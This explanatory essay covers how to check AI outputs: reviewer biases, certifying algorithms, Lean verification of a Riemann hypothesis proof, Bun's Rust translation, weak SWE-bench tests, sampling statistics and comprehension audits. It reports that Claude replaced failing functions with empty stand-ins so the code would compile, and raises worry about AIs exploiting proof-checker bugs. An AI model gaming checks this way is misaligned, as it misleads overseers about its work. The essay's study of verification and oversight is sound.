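A planner who changes a software forecast by half usually has a reason. They may know that a promotion starts next month or that a big customer has left, which past sales data wouldn't show. A change of 2% is more likely to be tinkering. A company could reasonably require planners to write down a reason for every change, and would probably lose little if this discouraged the small ones.

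Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested overrides at a car parts retailer. Software recommended products to remove from particular stores, and merchants could keep them. For each product, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of past overrides, because the same product went through both procedures at the same time.

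The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased profits on products whose sales were still growing but reduced them on mature and declining products. The average gain per growing product was about three times the average loss per older product, so the overall loss must come from the larger number of older products they kept. A growing product has a short sales history that understates future demand, and a merchant may know which new cars will soon need the part. The software already has most of the relevant evidence for a product that has sold for years. The retailer would probably do best to let merchants override the software only on growing products.

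People can also catch obviously absurd results. Anyone who looked at the prices could have stopped two errors described in *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca. Automatic pricing once set a textbook's price at $23 million, and another mistake priced thousands of products at £0.01, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000.

### Why reviewers side with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give less weight to other evidence. Seeing the machine's answer first exposes a reviewer to both biases.

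*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people checked an AI that was right 75% of the time. The questions came from law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two possible answers. In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with a language model, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answer every time.

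The second experiment gave people better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, with a warning that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it.

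Researching the AI's answer made participants more confident in it, even when it was wrong. The same happened in a later group that received a $15 bonus for most of their correct answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the AI's argument. A wrong argument usually contains several true statements, so a reviewer who checks them one by one may find a lot of support for a false conclusion.

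Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and scored 73% on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, although two others did very badly. A group of ten is too small to show that seeing the AI's answer makes good researchers do worse, but the result gives an overseer some reason to have reviewers write down their own opinion before they see the machine's.

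A third mechanism is that people miss a larger share of bad cases when those cases are rare, regardless of the machine's opinion. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. After a long run of harmless images, people tend to stop searching sooner and to demand stronger evidence before they report anything.

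Those percentages may not hold for bank accounts, because investigating an account takes much longer than glancing at an image. The effect matters most when people review cases that a machine has cleared. At the invented bank, 80% of the flagged accounts launder money, compared with about one in 1,700 of the cleared ones. An investigator who checks a sample of cleared accounts will see almost only sound customers. If the investigator overlooks 30% of the launderers in the sample, the bank's estimate of its misses will be 30% too low. Planting some known launderers in the sample would show how many the investigator overlooks.

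### Whether human review is a formality

Many laws and policies require a person to oversee automated decisions. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. The policies may even make things worse, because they make bad systems seem legitimate and let agencies blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies show evidence that the planned oversight works before they adopt a system. Dhanorkar and colleagues similarly criticize current frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, for assuming that oversight is feasible without specifying what it looks like in practice.

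Much of the evidence supports Green. MiDAS findings that had gone to an investigator were still wrong 44% of the time, and Recchia and colleagues' participants would have done as well by deferring to the AI. When an AI is usually right, a reviewer can also add more errors than they fix. Suppose an AI judges 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of those errors but overrules 4% of the 950 correct answers, which creates 38 new errors. The total rises from 50 to 58, although a manager who counted only the 30 corrections would think the review had succeeded.

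The forecasting results are the best evidence that people can improve on a machine's output. The car-parts merchants added value on growing products, and planners improved forecasts in most of the companies that Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues studied. Recchia and colleagues summarise a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments on people working with AI, which also found that people can help. The combination usually beat both the person and the AI when people were better at the task, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

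People can improve on a model's answers because of what they already know rather than because they are good at checking. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, people who worked with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. Perhaps many answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. This works only while people can answer questions that the model gets wrong, so the advantage shrinks as models get more questions right.

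Green is therefore right about reviewers who see only what the machine saw, but the case for human review is much stronger when reviewers can get other information. An overseer can tell which kind of review they have by asking what the reviewer consulted besides the alert. In Michigan, people who appealed got a hearing where they could present facts the agency had never had. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41% of cases.

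## Asking for an answer that a small check can confirm

A bank investigator who gets only a verdict from an AI must either redo some of the AI's work or trust the verdict. The bank can avoid both by requiring a certificate with the verdict. It then has to trust the procedure that checks the certificate, but not the AI that produced it.

### Certifying algorithms

The idea comes from ordinary software, as McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) recount in *Certifying Algorithms*. In 1991, LEDA, a library of programs for working with graphs, gained a program that decides whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any edges crossing. The program used a method known to be correct, but two years later a researcher sent LEDA's developers a graph that it had declared non-planar and a drawing of that graph in which no edges crossed. The developers needed days to find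 the bug. They decided that a program should justify its answers in a way that the user can easily check.

A certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an answer y and a certificate w. A separate program, the checker, reads all three and accepts only if w proves that y is the right answer for x.

Their simplest example is deciding whether a graph is bipartite, which means you can color each node red or green so that every edge joins a red node to a green one. A payment network would be bipartite if customers paid only shops and shops paid only customers. If the graph is bipartite, the coloring is the certificate, and the checker looks at each edge once to confirm that its ends have different colors.

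When the answer is no, the certificate is an odd cycle, a closed loop with an odd number of edges. Colors have to alternate around a loop, so in a loop of three accounts, if the first is red, the second must be green and the third red. But the third is linked to the first, which is also red. The checker only has to confirm that the edges exist, form a closed loop, and are odd in number.

To find these certificates, the algorithm colors one node red, its neighbors green, their neighbors red, and so on, recording which node gave each one its color. If an edge joins two nodes of the same color, the algorithm follows the records back from both nodes until the two paths meet. The two paths and that edge form an odd cycle.

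The user doesn't have to know any of this, or even that every non-bipartite graph contains an odd cycle. They only have to understand why an odd cycle makes a two-coloring impossible. Certificates suit AI systems, whose inner workings nobody fully understands, because a sound checker rejects a false answer no matter how it was produced.

A rejection is less informative than an acceptance because it means that either the answer or the certificate is wrong. An AI can therefore give the right answer and still fail the check. McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, covering most of the problems in an introductory course. They also show that every deterministic program can in principle produce a weaker kind of certificate, but their construction needs a proof that the program is correct, which nobody has for a language model.

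### Where the money could have gone

Suppose the invented bank asks its AI whether money from account A could have reached account B. If the AI says yes, it can list the transfers in time order. A clerk checks that the first transfer leaves A, the last arrives at B, and each one in the chain starts where the previous one ended and happens later.

If the AI answers no, it can supply a set of accounts that includes A but not B, with no transfers from inside the set to outside it. Money from A therefore can't reach B. A short program can check all 40 million transfers and report any that leave the set, so nobody has to read the set itself, which may contain half a million accounts.

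That certificate ignores dates, so sometimes it doesn't exist even though the AI is right. Consider four transfers:

| Transfer | Day |
|---|---|
| C pays B | 2 |
| A pays C | 5 |
| C pays D | 6 |
| D pays A | 8 |

C paid B three days before A's money arrived at C, so A's money can't have reached B. But any set of accounts that includes A and has no transfers out of it must also include C, and therefore B.

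The AI can solve this by labeling every account with the earliest day on which A's money could have arrived, or "never". A gets 0, C gets 5, D gets 6 and B gets "never". The program first confirms that A's label is 0 and B's is "never". Then, for each transfer made on or after the day in the sender's label, it confirms that the recipient's label is no later than the day of the transfer. C's payment to B on day 2 passes because C's label is 5. If C had paid B again on day 7, the program would reject the certificate because B's label would have to be 7 or earlier.

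This works because, on any route the money could have taken, the first recipient's label is no later than the day of the first transfer. The second transfer happens that day or later, so it also falls on or after its sender's label, and the same holds for each later transfer. If the route ended at B, B's label would be a date instead of "never". McConnell and colleagues describe a similar certificate for shortest paths, in which each node is labelled with a distance and the checker makes one comparison per edge.

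Both certificates cover only the records that the program reads, so they can't rule out that someone withdrew the money in cash and deposited it elsewhere, or sent it through another bank. The program must also read the bank's own ledger, because an AI that supplied the list of transfers could leave some out.

The claim that money from A "could have reached" B is also weak. If A pays C £20 and C later pays B £50,000, there is a route from A to B, but it hardly shows that A funded B. Large employers and shops probably connect most pairs of accounts in this way. The bank can ask for more, for example that each transfer pass on at least 90% of the previous one within two days. The AI can certify that too, but someone at the bank has to choose the percentage and the time limit.

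This check can't prove that an account launders money, whatever numbers it uses, because the ledger doesn't record intent. A family business that pays itself through its subsidiaries would pass the same check as a criminal ring.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody had to read

In mathematics, a certificate can settle the whole claim. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer normally does the checking because there are so many steps.

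On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), having confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the files compile and prove that statement, and that the proof is valid.

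Only the first of these required mathematical judgment about what a text means, and that text is very short. It states that wherever the zeta function (a particular function of complex numbers) equals zero, apart from the negative even integers, the real part of the input is 1/2. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, thanks to a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. This is reassuring because people who write a statement before a proof exists can't adjust it to fit the proof.

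Software could check for the other ways to cheat. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results. A changed definition of the zeta function would change what the statement means, so Sutherland compared the 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical. A proof can also assume its own conclusion by declaring it an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, but this proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Two independently written programs also checked the full 61.6-gigabyte exported proof, one in 28 minutes and the other in just over three.

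Every Lean proof must pass a small trusted component called the kernel, but the kernel itself can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a spike in bugs found in the kernel and other checkers during 2026, because AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner has not seen one do so unless someone asked it to. Running several checkers helps, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and this checker was among those used on the Riemann proof.

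The amount a person must check therefore depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. For other theorems, checking the statement and definitions can still be a lot of work. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, discusses a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully.

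Even a short statement can contain a mistake. The same post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. That mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because every checker will accept the proof.

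A valid proof may also prove something other than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 theorems among them that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the paper could easily assume that the check covered the main result.

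A certificate can confirm that an answer is correct without explaining why. Mathematicians knew that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was true before they understood why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide to the proof for human readers. Its November 22 draft ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

### A million assertions for Bun

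Most software has no formal statement of what it should do. Developers instead use tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Unlike a proof, which covers every input, these tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. In May 2026, its creator had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. The original had 535,496 lines, the translation took 11 days, and the change added more than a million lines. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so the account comes from someone with an interest in the translation's success.

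Sumner spent most of those days watching the automated process and correcting it, while other copies of Claude reviewed the code. Much of the confidence in the new version came from Bun's existing tests, which make about a million individual comparisons. The team had written them in TypeScript, which neither version of the program was written in, so the same tests could run against both. In the first full run, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 were still failing, and eventually everything passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. By July 19, Willison (2026) had found signs that the Rust version was running on millions of devices.

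These tests were a good check because they existed before the translation and covered what the program should do, not how it should do it. An easier check, whether the code compiled, proved misleading. When Sumner asked for all the parts to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions, and the full tests would presumably have caught many of the stand-ins later.

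A test suite with a million assertions can still miss a lot. Bun's developers ran theirs on every change to the old program, along with a tool that detects memory errors, and they still kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. A translation that passes the same tests could contain similar faults. Sumner chose Rust partly because its compiler rejects many memory errors before the program runs. That protection doesn't extend to sections that developers mark as "unsafe", which the team planned to reduce gradually after the release.

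### Tests that ask too little or too much

Researchers have measured how often weak tests let bad code through. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with tests that people screened for fairness. An AI agent reads a report of the problem, called an issue, and writes a patch. The problem counts as solved if the patch passes the tests.

Suppose a program crashes on an empty list. An agent's patch stops the crash but also makes the program ignore lists with one item. If the tests try only the empty list, the patch passes. To find gaps like this, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote tests for code that the original tests never ran. They then generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests that would expose them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell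 from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) counts the released results for all 39 agents. The stronger tests rejected 2,682 of 14,446 passing patches, or 18.6%.

Some of those patches may be correct. Yu, Cao and colleagues derived their tests from the fix that the project's developers had adopted, and a test may require something that only this fix does. In the example, the official fix might display "List must not be empty", and a test might require those exact words even though the issue never mentioned them. To address this problem, they inspected all 500 problems in the benchmark by hand and repaired tests that were too specific in 53 of them.

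Shen and colleagues think many overly strict tests remain. To see how well AI reviewers judge patches for Django, a framework for building websites, they took 60 that the stronger tests had rejected and 30 that had passed. When they rechecked the labels, they decided that eight of the rejected patches were correct. They had a language model classify the other 52 by whether the issue required the behavior that the failing test checked. It classified the behavior as required for 6, not required for 32 and unclear for 14.

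If those proportions held for all 39 agents, between 2% and 6% of passing patches would have deserved rejection, not the 18.6% that the stronger tests rejected. But in the recheck, three of the 30 patches that had passed were also wrong, because they mishandled some input that no test tried. At that rate, the stronger tests would have missed bad patches amounting to about another 8% of all the patches. These are very rough figures from one framework. No person confirmed the language model's judgments about what the issues required, and Shen works for a company whose product has an AI review every change, so overly strict labels would make that kind of product look worse than it is.

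The true share of bad patches is therefore probably below 18.6%, though it doesn't look negligible. Much of the dispute is about what the specification is, which no test can settle. An overseer who wants only what the issue asks for would find many of the rejected patches fine, but a maintainer who expects a patch to match the rest of the project, including its unwritten conventions, might agree with the stricter tests.

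### Checking a chemist's steps

A program can confirm many small facts about a molecule from a drawing, such as how many rings it has or whether a proposed product contains the right atoms, though it can't confirm that the molecule is non-toxic. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to States*, built a benchmark around such checks. A language model has to write its reasoning in a fixed template, giving for example the atom where it makes a change, the fragment it adds and the resulting molecule. A program recomputes whatever it can, and for many tasks it also compares the steps with a reference solution.

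To test the program, three chemists judged the steps in 300 solutions. The program agreed with their majority verdict on 87.4% of the steps, while the chemists agreed with one another on 90.1%. This comparison slightly favors the program, because a majority verdict varies less than one chemist's opinion and so is easier to match. Even so, the program came close to an expert at almost no cost per step. The chemists' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.79, compared with 0.55 for the two chemists who judged whether whole reactions were feasible. Experts may therefore agree more easily about small, definite steps.

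The program's assessments differed from the chemists' mostly on tasks with several valid solutions, such as planning how to make a molecule. The program compares each answer with one reference, so it can mark a sound alternative as wrong.

Checks that need no reference have the opposite weakness, because they can pass wrong answers. In one task, the model ranks three sets of reaction conditions by how much product they would yield. On average, 99.4% of the eight models' solutions passed all the internal checks, but only 11.6% matched the reference. The models picked the best of the three sets about 35% of the time, little better than the one-third expected from guessing.

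### How to ask for a certificate

Take the alert from the invented bank, "Account 7 launders money through this ring, score 0.93".

1. **State the claim so that the records could prove it wrong.** "Launders money through this ring" might become "£40,000 left account 7 on March 3, passed through four other accounts, and at least £36,000 was back by March 9".

2. **Classify each part.** Of the three claims mixed together in this alert, only the existence of the ring can have a certificate. The bank needs other evidence for the score and for the judgment about intent. If the AI adds that no other account took part, it is claiming an absence, and the bank must first define what taking part means.

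3. **Ask for the certificate and run the check independently.** The checker should read the bank's ledger, and the AI should not be able to edit either one. Before relying on the checker, someone should give it false certificates, for example with two dates swapped or a transfer missing, and make sure that it rejects them. Some claims have no short certificate, and for a few of those an interactive proof, in which the checker questions the AI, may work instead.

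4. **Have an expert review the specification by hand.** The specification is the claim as the checker will test it, with all its definitions and thresholds. It is usually short enough to read in full, unlike the data, so this is a good use of an expert's time. The expert should try to describe an innocent account that would meet it and a guilty one that wouldn't. The family business with subsidiaries meets it. A launderer who leaves the money in the fourth account until March 10 does not, and the bank will miss that launderer unless it changes the dates or looks for the account in some other way.

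## Checking a random sample

Investigators can spot-check a bank's cleared accounts by fully examining a few hundred, chosen at random, and estimating from those how many of the rest are sound. This is useful because no short certificate can show that all the accounts are sound, and nobody has time to examine every one. Spot-checks work for almost any kind of judgment, including judgments about intent, as long as an investigator with enough time can get a single case right.

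### How to run a spot-check

1. Define the population. The bank lists every decision that the sample should represent, such as all the accounts the AI cleared in March, and writes down what counts as an error. The result won't apply to anything missing from the list.

2. Fix in advance what result would stop the use of the AI. People who like a system can usually find a reason to excuse a bad result once they have seen it. Suppose a software firm can accept faults in at most 5% of the many thousands of changes its AI writes, and plans to examine 300. It could let the AI continue if no more than eight of the 300 are faulty, because an AI with a fault rate of 5% would do that well only about 3% of the time. This is a strict rule. An AI with a fault rate of 2% would fail it about 15% of the time, and the firm can reduce that risk only by examining more changes.

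3. Draw the cases at random. A computer should pick them after the AI's decisions are final. Nobody should swap a difficult case for an easier one, because the AI probably made more mistakes on the difficult ones.

4. Examine each case fully, without showing the reviewer the AI's verdict. An investigator who receives only cleared accounts knows the verdict already, so the bank should mix in flagged accounts, along with the planted launderers that test the investigators.

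5. Compute an interval as well as a percentage. If 3 of 300 accounts turn out to be bad, the rate in the sample is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval for the whole population runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a share p of all cases are errors. One random draw avoids them with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all avoid them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

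1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a year later the invented bank has a better AI, which flags 1,000 accounts and clears the other 1,999,000. Investigators examine 300 of the flagged accounts and find no false alarms. If 1% of the flags were false, a sample of 300 would contain no false alarms only 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, of the time. So the bank can be about 95% confident that the rate of false alarms is below 1%.

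The rule of three is a shortcut that puts the highest error rate still compatible with a clean sample at about 3/n, where n is the sample size. It comes from setting the probability of a clean sample, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 0.05, where p is the error rate. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A clean sample of 300 puts the limit at about 1%, and one of 3,000 puts it at about 0.1%.

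The statistician Hanley published the rule in 1983 in a paper on whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that an operation is safe because none of their patients has had a complication.

The formula assumes that the draws are independent, so its upper limit is slightly too high when the sample is a large part of the population. The bank examined 300 of the 1,000 flagged accounts, and an exact calculation gives 95% confidence that at most eight of the 1,000, or 0.8%, are false alarms.

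### Looking for misses among the cleared accounts

The same 300 examinations are much less useful for checking the cleared accounts. Suppose that 200 of the 1,999,000 launder money, or about one in 10,000. A random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the bank would have to examine about 30,000 accounts, which would take its investigators more than eight years. The original AI missed 1,200 launderers, and a sample of 300 would still include none of them about five times out of six.

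Finding no bad accounts in a random sample of 300 would still let the bank conclude that fewer than 1% of the cleared accounts are bad. But 1% of them is about 20,000 accounts, a hundred times the real number of misses. A manager may well be reassured by this result, even though it was almost certain in advance.

Treating the 20,000 as an estimate would also be a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who, to be cautious, use the upper limit in later calculations may make worse decisions. The paper recommends combining the clean sample with any other information about the rate, and carrying the full range of uncertainty into the decision. For the bank, that other information might include how many launderers the police have found at similar banks.

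All these figures assume that investigators recognize every launderer they examine. If they recognize only 70%, the chance of finding one is 1 − (1 − 0.7p)ⁿ, and the bank needs nearly 43,000 examinations instead of 30,000.

It can do far better by sampling where misses are likely. Suppose that 100 of the 200 missed launderers are among the 10,000 cleared accounts with the highest scores, those the AI almost flagged. One account in 100 in that group belongs to a launderer, so 300 random draws from it have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

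### Sampling just below the alert threshold

Banks already do this with their older monitoring systems. In below-the-line testing, investigators examine a sample of cases that fell just short of triggering an alert. If many of them are suspicious, the threshold is too high. In above-the-line testing, they look at cases just over the threshold, and if almost none are suspicious, the bank may be able to raise the threshold. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's guidance, *Transaction Monitoring, Screening and Suspicious Transaction Reporting* (2023), suggests both methods.

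The regulator's review of current practice, HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), describes a bank that, like the one in the earlier case study, lets a model close low-risk alerts automatically. This bank also has staff check a sample of the closed alerts, and it tracks the percentage that the system closed wrongly.

The test is useful only if the bank acts on it. U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, ran below-threshold tests from 2007 until April 2012. It had capped the number of alerts its software could produce based on how many staff it had. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, reports in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) that the bank's staff concluded in November 2011 that half of the transactions they had sampled over the past year had led to a report to the authorities.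 *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, gives a range for that share of more than 25% to as much as 80%.

Employees asked for lower thresholds and more staff. The bank, which had about 30 investigators, stopped the tests instead. In 2018 its parent company agreed to pay $528 million and admitted its conduct. A stopping rule fixed in advance might not have changed the bank's decision, but it would have made it harder for the bank to put off discussing the results.

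When the bank finally reviewed six months of activity, it generated 24,179 more alerts, which led to 2,121 reports. That is about nine reports per 100 alerts, far below the 50% from the earlier tests. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because one report can cover several alerts and the later review may have covered other gaps in the monitoring. But one would expect a lower rate further from the threshold, so a bank shouldn't assume that the rate just below the threshold holds for everything beneath it.

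US banks can't rely on regulators to tell them how to sample the decisions of generative and agentic AI. US guidance on testing banks' models changed on April 17, 2026, according to the consultancy Stout. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that the new version excludes both kinds of AI.

### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling extends below-threshold testing, which covers only one band of accounts, to the whole population. The bank divides the accounts into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each, taking more from the groups where it expects errors. To estimate the total number of errors, it multiplies the error rate in each sample by the size of that group and adds up the results.

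Suppose the bank examines 300 of the 10,000 highest-scored cleared accounts and finds three launderers, then examines 300 of the other 1,989,000 and finds none.

| Group | Accounts | Examined | Launderers found | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored | 10,000 | 300 | 3 | 100 |
| All others | 1,989,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 100 missed launderers. Pooling the samples would greatly overstate the number, because the bank drew half of its sample from a tiny, high-risk group. The pooled rate is 3 out of 600, or 0.5%, which would give almost 10,000 missed launderers if applied to all 1,999,000 accounts.

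The intervals are still wide. For the high-scored group, the 95% interval runs from about 20 to 290 launderers. For the others, the rule of three gives an upper limit of nearly 20,000. If the second hundred launderers are in that group, 300 draws have a 1.5% chance of finding one. Stratified sampling has caught some launderers and shown that the threshold is probably too high, but the total number of misses is still very uncertain.

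How well this works also depends on how the bank forms the groups. If the AI's scores were unrelated to which of the cleared accounts belonged to launderers, the 10,000 highest-scored accounts would contain only about one of the 200 missed launderers, and sampling there would be no better than sampling elsewhere. The AI is worst at detecting the launderers it scores lowest, so a sensible bank would reserve some of its draws for low-scored accounts. It would also form some groups by features that the AI did not choose, such as the type of business or the age of the account.

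### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

Another way to get more out of each examination is to have an AI label everything and use the human sample to correct for its errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this into a general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They acknowledge that the version for averages is close to a much older technique from survey sampling.

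Suppose the bank's system closed 20,400 alerts last year, and the bank wants to know what share it should have reported. Investigators examine 400 of them, chosen at random. A second AI labels those 400 and also the remaining 20,000. On the 400, the labels compare as follows:

| | Investigators: report | Investigators: close |
|---|---|---|
| AI: report | 76 | 16 |
| AI: close | 4 | 304 |

Investigators would have reported 80 of the 400 sampled alerts, or 20%. The AI would have reported 92, or 23%, so it overestimates by 3 percentage points. The AI would report 24% of the other 20,000 alerts. Subtracting the 3 points gives an estimate that investigators would report 21% of them.

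In symbols, let f be the AI's label and Y the investigator's, with 1 for "report" and 0 for "close". The estimate is the average of f over the 20,000 alerts minus the average of f − Y over the 400. The 95% interval extends on either side of it by

1.96 × √(variance of f − Y / 400 + variance of f / 20,000).

The variances are 0.0491 and 0.1824, which makes the margin about 2.3 percentage points. The 400 human labels alone would have given an estimate of 20% with a margin of 3.9 points. Without the AI's labels, investigators would have had to examine about 1,200 alerts to reach a margin of 2.3 points. The AI's labels alone would have given an estimate of 24%, which is outside the interval.

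The gain comes from the first term under the root. Investigators' labels vary a lot from one alert to the next, but if the AI is usually right, the differences between its labels and theirs vary much less. A consistent bias in the AI does no harm, because the formula subtracts the bias measured in the human sample.

Frequent errors in both directions do make the estimate less precise. Suppose the AI mislabeled 30% of alerts, too high as often as too low. The margin of error would be about 5.4 points, which is worse than ignoring the AI. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by multiplying the AI's labels by a weight that depends on how good they are. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the AI's labels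 are biased.

*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several AI systems that differ in cost and accuracy. The procedure decides which systems label each case, and sends a case to a person more often when the AI labels leave more doubt. A bank could use this to run a cheap model on every alert and an expensive one only on the hard alerts.

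The method requires that the 400 alerts be a random sample and that the AI not have trained on the investigators' answers for them. Both conditions are easy to break. The method also assumes those answers are correct, so it can't correct the investigators' mistakes.

Rare errors are a more serious problem. If investigators examine 300 cleared accounts and agree with the AI on every one, f − Y is zero for each account, so its measured variance is also zero and the formula gives a margin of error close to zero. The bank would seem to know its miss rate almost exactly without having seen a miss. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give versions that don't rely on this approximation, but no method can measure an AI's misses from a sample that doesn't contain any. The bank would do better to use the rule of three.

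### Asking people to explain AI-written work

A spot-check of code or research can take days per case, and the reviewer has to know the project well. In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield proposed a different use of sampling, called a comprehension audit. Auditors pick a piece of work that AI helped produce at an AI lab, such as an experiment or a change to how the lab trains its models. They then test whether the people responsible for the work understand it.

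The audit is similar to an oral exam. The auditors first study the work without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram. The team can use AI to find and display files, but not to analyze them or answer questions. The required depth of understanding has three tiers:

- Deep understanding of the architecture and design, how the software behaves, and the process that led to it. For any question, at least one person on the team must have an adequate answer.
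- Good familiarity with the key findings and the analysis of results.
- Limited understanding of why a trained model behaves as it does. The team only has to know as much about this as the field in general.

The work can pass, pass with conditions, or fail. If it fails, the team has to stop developing it, and the lab can't release anything that depends on it until the team shows that it has fixed the problem. If a team fails repeatedly, the lab suspends the team's permission to release work and withdraws the affected releases.

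If teams don't understand a quarter of their work, the lab needs 17 random audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one such failure, according to the detection formula. If they don't understand 5% of it, the lab needs 90. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore let auditors choose some work that looks risky, such as work from a team that produces much more code than before while reviewers comment less, but the lab can estimate how common failures are only from the random audits.

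The case for these audits is that approval means little if the person approving doesn't know what the work does, and ordinary records don't show whether they know. In an invented example from the proposal, reviewers had approved every change to a program that picks the best of several trained models, and all its tests had passed. The team described the design well, but when the team lead was asked about training runs that stop early, he or she said the program left them out of the ranking. In fact, the program gave those runs the median score of the others, so an unfinished model could win. Nobody on the team knew whether one had, and the work failed the audit.

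Comprehension audits also have some experimental support. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and deferred less to automation. They also cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI to learn a programming library understood it less well. But nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a frontier lab. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit.

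The main objection is that people can understand work that is wrong. In a second invented example, an engineer gets an odd benchmark result, runs the test again under different conditions, and reports only the second result, but can't justify leaving out the first. The engineer still passes the audit, with recommendations, because they know what was done and can discuss its weaknesses. The stated reasons for allowing this are that it keeps the measure of understanding separate from the quality of the work and gives people no reason to hide mistakes.

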